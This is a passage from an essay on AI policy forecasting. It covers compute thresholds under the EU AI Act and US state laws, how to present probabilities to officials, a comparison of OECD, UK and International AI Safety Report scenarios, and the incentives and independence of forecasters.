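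The AI Act leaves room for both purposes. *Recital 111*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official EU guide to the law, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises with the technology. It also calls the threshold "initial" and lists better algorithms among the reasons to adjust it, which could justify lowering it.

The EU also made the threshold easy to change. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" through a delegated act, which doesn't need a new law. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, including after a warning from its scientific panel.

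The Commission has been slow to use the first of these powers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

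The official text of 27 July 2026 still had the original figure. Six days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this power includes fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

California instead requires a yearly review of its thresholds. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but the legislature has to make any changes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services whose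 annual reports could prompt legislators to reconsider the figures.

An official EU body can change the threshold, but it has no deadline for deciding. In California, the department must meet a deadline but can only recommend changes. If the legislature took a year to act on a recommendation, the largest training runs would grow another fourfold in the meantime. The revenue test helps by excluding small developers regardless of how compute changes, but it could also exclude a small company with a dangerous model.

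A legislature could avoid both problems by writing a default into the law. If it wanted to cover only the leading models, the threshold could rise fourfold every January unless a named official published reasons for a different figure. A separate test of dangerous abilities could then extend the law to models that need much less training.

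## Reporting a forecast to decision-makers

A legislator deciding on a compute threshold may read only one paragraph of a forecast and remember only a phrase from it. Sempere points out that modern forecasting research began as a way to make US intelligence reports more useful, and those reports directly informed decisions. AI forecasters mostly publish predictions with little connection to any decision. Sempere has often found it more useful to study a topic in depth and write a report that contains predictions.

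A forecast for officials should give the claim, its probability, the period it covers, the baseline, the main reason, what would change it, and what has changed since the last version. All of this fits in a short paragraph. Here is one for the agency's claim about month-long software projects, with the estimate lowered to 75%:

> By the end of 2029, a single AI agent will likely (75%) complete at least 11 of our 20 month-long software projects to reviewers' satisfaction. Our main reason is that the length of task AI can do now doubles every three to four months. If it doubled only every seven months, as it used to, we would expect an agent to reach 11 projects around the end of 2030. Ten accepted projects by the end of 2027 would raise our estimate, and a return to seven-month doubling would lower it. Although AI progress has not slowed, we have lowered our estimate from 90% because agents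 do worse on ordinary work than on tests.

Without the last sentence, an official who saw 90% fall to 75% might conclude that AI had slowed, much as newspapers misread the AI Futures Project's revised dates. The baseline shows officials how much the forecast depends on its main reason.

Officials can also mistake a change in the question for a change in the agency's view. If the agency replaced its twenty projects with harder ones and lowered its estimate from 75% to 60%, it should also publish its current estimate for the old twenty. If that were still 75%, officials would know that the agency's view of AI had not changed.

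### What readers take "likely" to mean

In March 1951 US intelligence officers described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. An official who would prepare for war at a 30% chance or higher would have acted on some of those readings and not on others.

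Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed giving each word a fixed range. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought numbers gave a false impression of precision. US intelligence agencies now have a similar scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose 2015 version sets these bands:

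| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance of the event, and confidence is how good the evidence is. A 75% estimate based on ten years of data and one based on a single interview have the same likelihood, but the second could change much more next month.

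A scale of probability words works only if readers know it, and official scales differ. "Likely" means 55–75% to British intelligence analysts and at least 66% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood the IPCC's terms. Participants took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's scientists had intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought participants closer to the intended meaning.

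The position of the numbers also matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements containing the directive's probability words. People's interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time without a guide, and 66% of the time when the numeric range appeared in brackets after the word. A table that opened with a click made little difference, and neither did a note that appeared when readers pointed at the word. Few participants were officials, and the experiment measured understanding, not the quality of decisions. Still, the result is a good reason to put the numbers in the sentence rather than in an appendix.

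A single number is better than a band. US Intelligence Community Directive 203 labels any probability from 20% to 45% "unlikely", so a forecast could double from 22% to 44% without its label changing. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 spans three of the directive's labels, "unlikely", "roughly even" and "likely". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) tested the effect of rounding on nearly 900,000 forecasts about world politics. Rounding them to bands like the directive's made them less accurate, so the extra precision contained information.

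A forecaster who writes that AI "could" replace most office workers by 2030 has not yet given officials a forecast, because almost anything could happen. Scales that assign probabilities to words such as "likely" have no entry for "could".

### Three official assessments

Official assessments of AI's direction mostly avoid probabilities. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five scenarios that departments can test their policies against.

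| Assessment | Probabilities | Alternative paths | Indicators | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | None for the paths, but some from forecasting studies | Four, from the OECD | Trends such as compute and time horizon, without thresholds | Second edition, after two interim updates |
| Hobbs and colleagues | None | Four, with two variants of each | Scores from 1 to 5 for nine abilities, and a chart of task length on each path | One version, using evidence up to October 2025 |
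| Government Office for Science | None for the stories | Five stories, on three paths for capability | Left to each department | Second version, with a list of changes |

There is a case for leaving probabilities out. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress, and the evidence did not rule out any of the four paths. Sarma and colleagues add that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But while a department can learn from a scenario without a probability that its plan would fail if AI displaced most office workers, it can't learn whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost of a better plan.

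When scenarios come without probabilities, readers supply their own. Britain's health department, adapting the five scenarios, treated highly capable AI as a certainty and dropped the two in which progress slows. That choice may have been sensible, but it was a forecast made without a stated probability.

The British report also makes judgements about likelihood outside the stories. Its key findings say without qualification that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". They also say the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated", although in one of the five stories many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The report evidently treats that story as less likely than a concentrated market, but a reader can't tell whether its probability is meant to be 40% or 5%.

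In the OECD assessment's slowest scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025, while in the British assessment's it is substantially more capable than in 2026. Models have improved so much this year that a stall at the 2025 level is no longer plausible, at least in software and mathematics. Progress could still stall later at a higher level, so the OECD scenario needs a new starting point. The British assessment leaves out a stall without giving its probability, so readers can't tell whether a stall was considered impossible or merely less useful for testing policies.

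A forecast that "progress continues" also needs a baseline. The British introduction reports that METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. An annex to the same report gives a doubling time of seven months. Officials could read "continues" as either rate, and the two give very different forecasts for 2030.

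Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that progress that recently took six years would soon take two. Superforecasters gave 8%, but their estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Officials can use that conditional estimate to decide what to watch for and to see how much it would change the forecast.

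Experts gave even odds of AI scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. The miss is embarrassing, but it shows that the experts expected much slower progress in mathematics. The four paths can't fail this way because they cover almost everything that AI progress could do, so one of them will probably look right in 2030.

Without probabilities, readers also can't judge how impressive the report's own record is. Bengio and colleagues write that events since the first edition have "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress it outlined. The report's leaders have at least kept it current. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they published an interim update in October 2025, nine months after the first edition.

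The British list of changes is the most useful of the three for tracking revisions. It matches each new story to an old one and explains why their scores changed. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the team now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. But some entries reflect a decision to tell a different story rather than new evidence about AI. The list also contains mistakes. It raises Slow Burn's score for access to AI from 1 to 2, but the score in the story is 3, and different pages date the earlier report to January 2024, April 2024 and April 2025. Someone outside the team should check such a list before publication, because many readers will read only the list.

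Officials who read all three assessments should not count them as three independent opinions. Two of them use the same paths. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on or reviewed the British assessment. The OECD and British assessments use identical words to describe the robots in their fastest path. The UK AI Security Institute provides the Safety Report's secretariat and helped produce the British stories.

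### Forecasts that change what they predict

Bengio and colleagues offer Moore's law as a historical parallel for their "progress continues" path. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Sarma and colleagues describe how the US chip industry's 1994 roadmap used this observation as a baseline, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their spending. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace.

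A trend can be unusually steady when suppliers and customers plan around it, but it can end abruptly if the plan stops being profitable. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may similarly speed up that progress by attracting talent and money for computing power. This weakens investor spending as a signal, though it is one of those that Sarma and colleagues rate as highly robust. If investors are spending because they believe the forecasts, their spending is poor evidence that the forecasts are right.

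Warnings may have the same effect. Sempere quotes a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Yudkowsky had spent years warning about AGI's dangers. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, but did not say whether the warnings themselves had done this.

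Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack is 30% if the government does nothing and 10% if it strengthens its defences, which it will do only if the published forecast is above 20%. No single published number can then be correct, because any forecast above 20% lowers the true chance to 10%, and any forecast of 20% or less leaves it at 30%.

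The forecaster should therefore publish both numbers and say which policy each assumes. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts for another reason: officials have often ignored forecasts that don't show how a decision would change the outcome. In the example, comparing the two numbers shows that stronger defences would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score. As Sempere points out, if the government acts, nobody will learn whether 30% was right. Ten years without an attack could mean that good policy prevented one or that the danger never existed. A forecaster can reduce this problem by adding predictions about things the policy won't affect, such as whether AI will be able to carry out the attack on a test network by a given date. If those predictions keep turning out wrong, the 30% deserves less trust.

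### Forecasters with something to gain

Company leaders tend to predict too much too soon, and can raise money more easily when expectations are high. Investors gain when others share their optimism. Campaigners for a slowdown get more attention when danger seems close, while a scholar known for predicting slow change has a reputation to protect. The agency also has an interest, because a forecast that capable AI agents will arrive soon supports its request for more model testers.

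Even a forecaster with no employer to please can have odd incentives. Sempere gives the example of a paid question on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. If it does, the prize would matter little to a forecaster who shares in that wealth, so the forecaster has a reason to answer "no".

Disclosing funding and access helps readers know where to look for bias. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Earlier disclosure would have let readers ask for a test on problems OpenAI had never seen, though it would not have shown whether the access had affected the result.

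Readers also struggle to correct for a forecaster's interest once they know about it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave higher estimates than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the estimates enough. A second estimate from someone with no stake, or with the opposite stake, will probably help more than a disclosure on the last page of a briefing.

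RAND's review discloses its funding sources and the language models that drafted most of it. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies whose future the review discusses. Readers can't tell from the disclosure whether the models' origin influenced the draft, but they can check the review's claims against its references.

Independent checkers can rerun a forecasting model, find errors in its code and test whether small changes in the assumptions move the forecast date. They can also make sure that a reported score belongs to the version of a model that people can use. Meta's entry on a public leaderboard, for example, was a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report. They want forecasting institutions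 to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and several kinds of institution to do the checking so that it doesn't depend on one funder.

Checkers still depend on access. METR could examine Anthropic's records, but the company redacted much of the evidence, and a tester who will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to soften criticism. Checking also can't supply a track record for AGI forecasts or remove a mistake that everybody shares. Sayash Kapoor, who expects slow change, and Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI research could speed itself up, both helped write the Safety Report. People who disagree this much will catch many of each other's errors. But both sides of the dispute over *AI 2027* underestimated how soon AI would make scientific discoveries by itself, so no reviewer from either side would have objected to that error.
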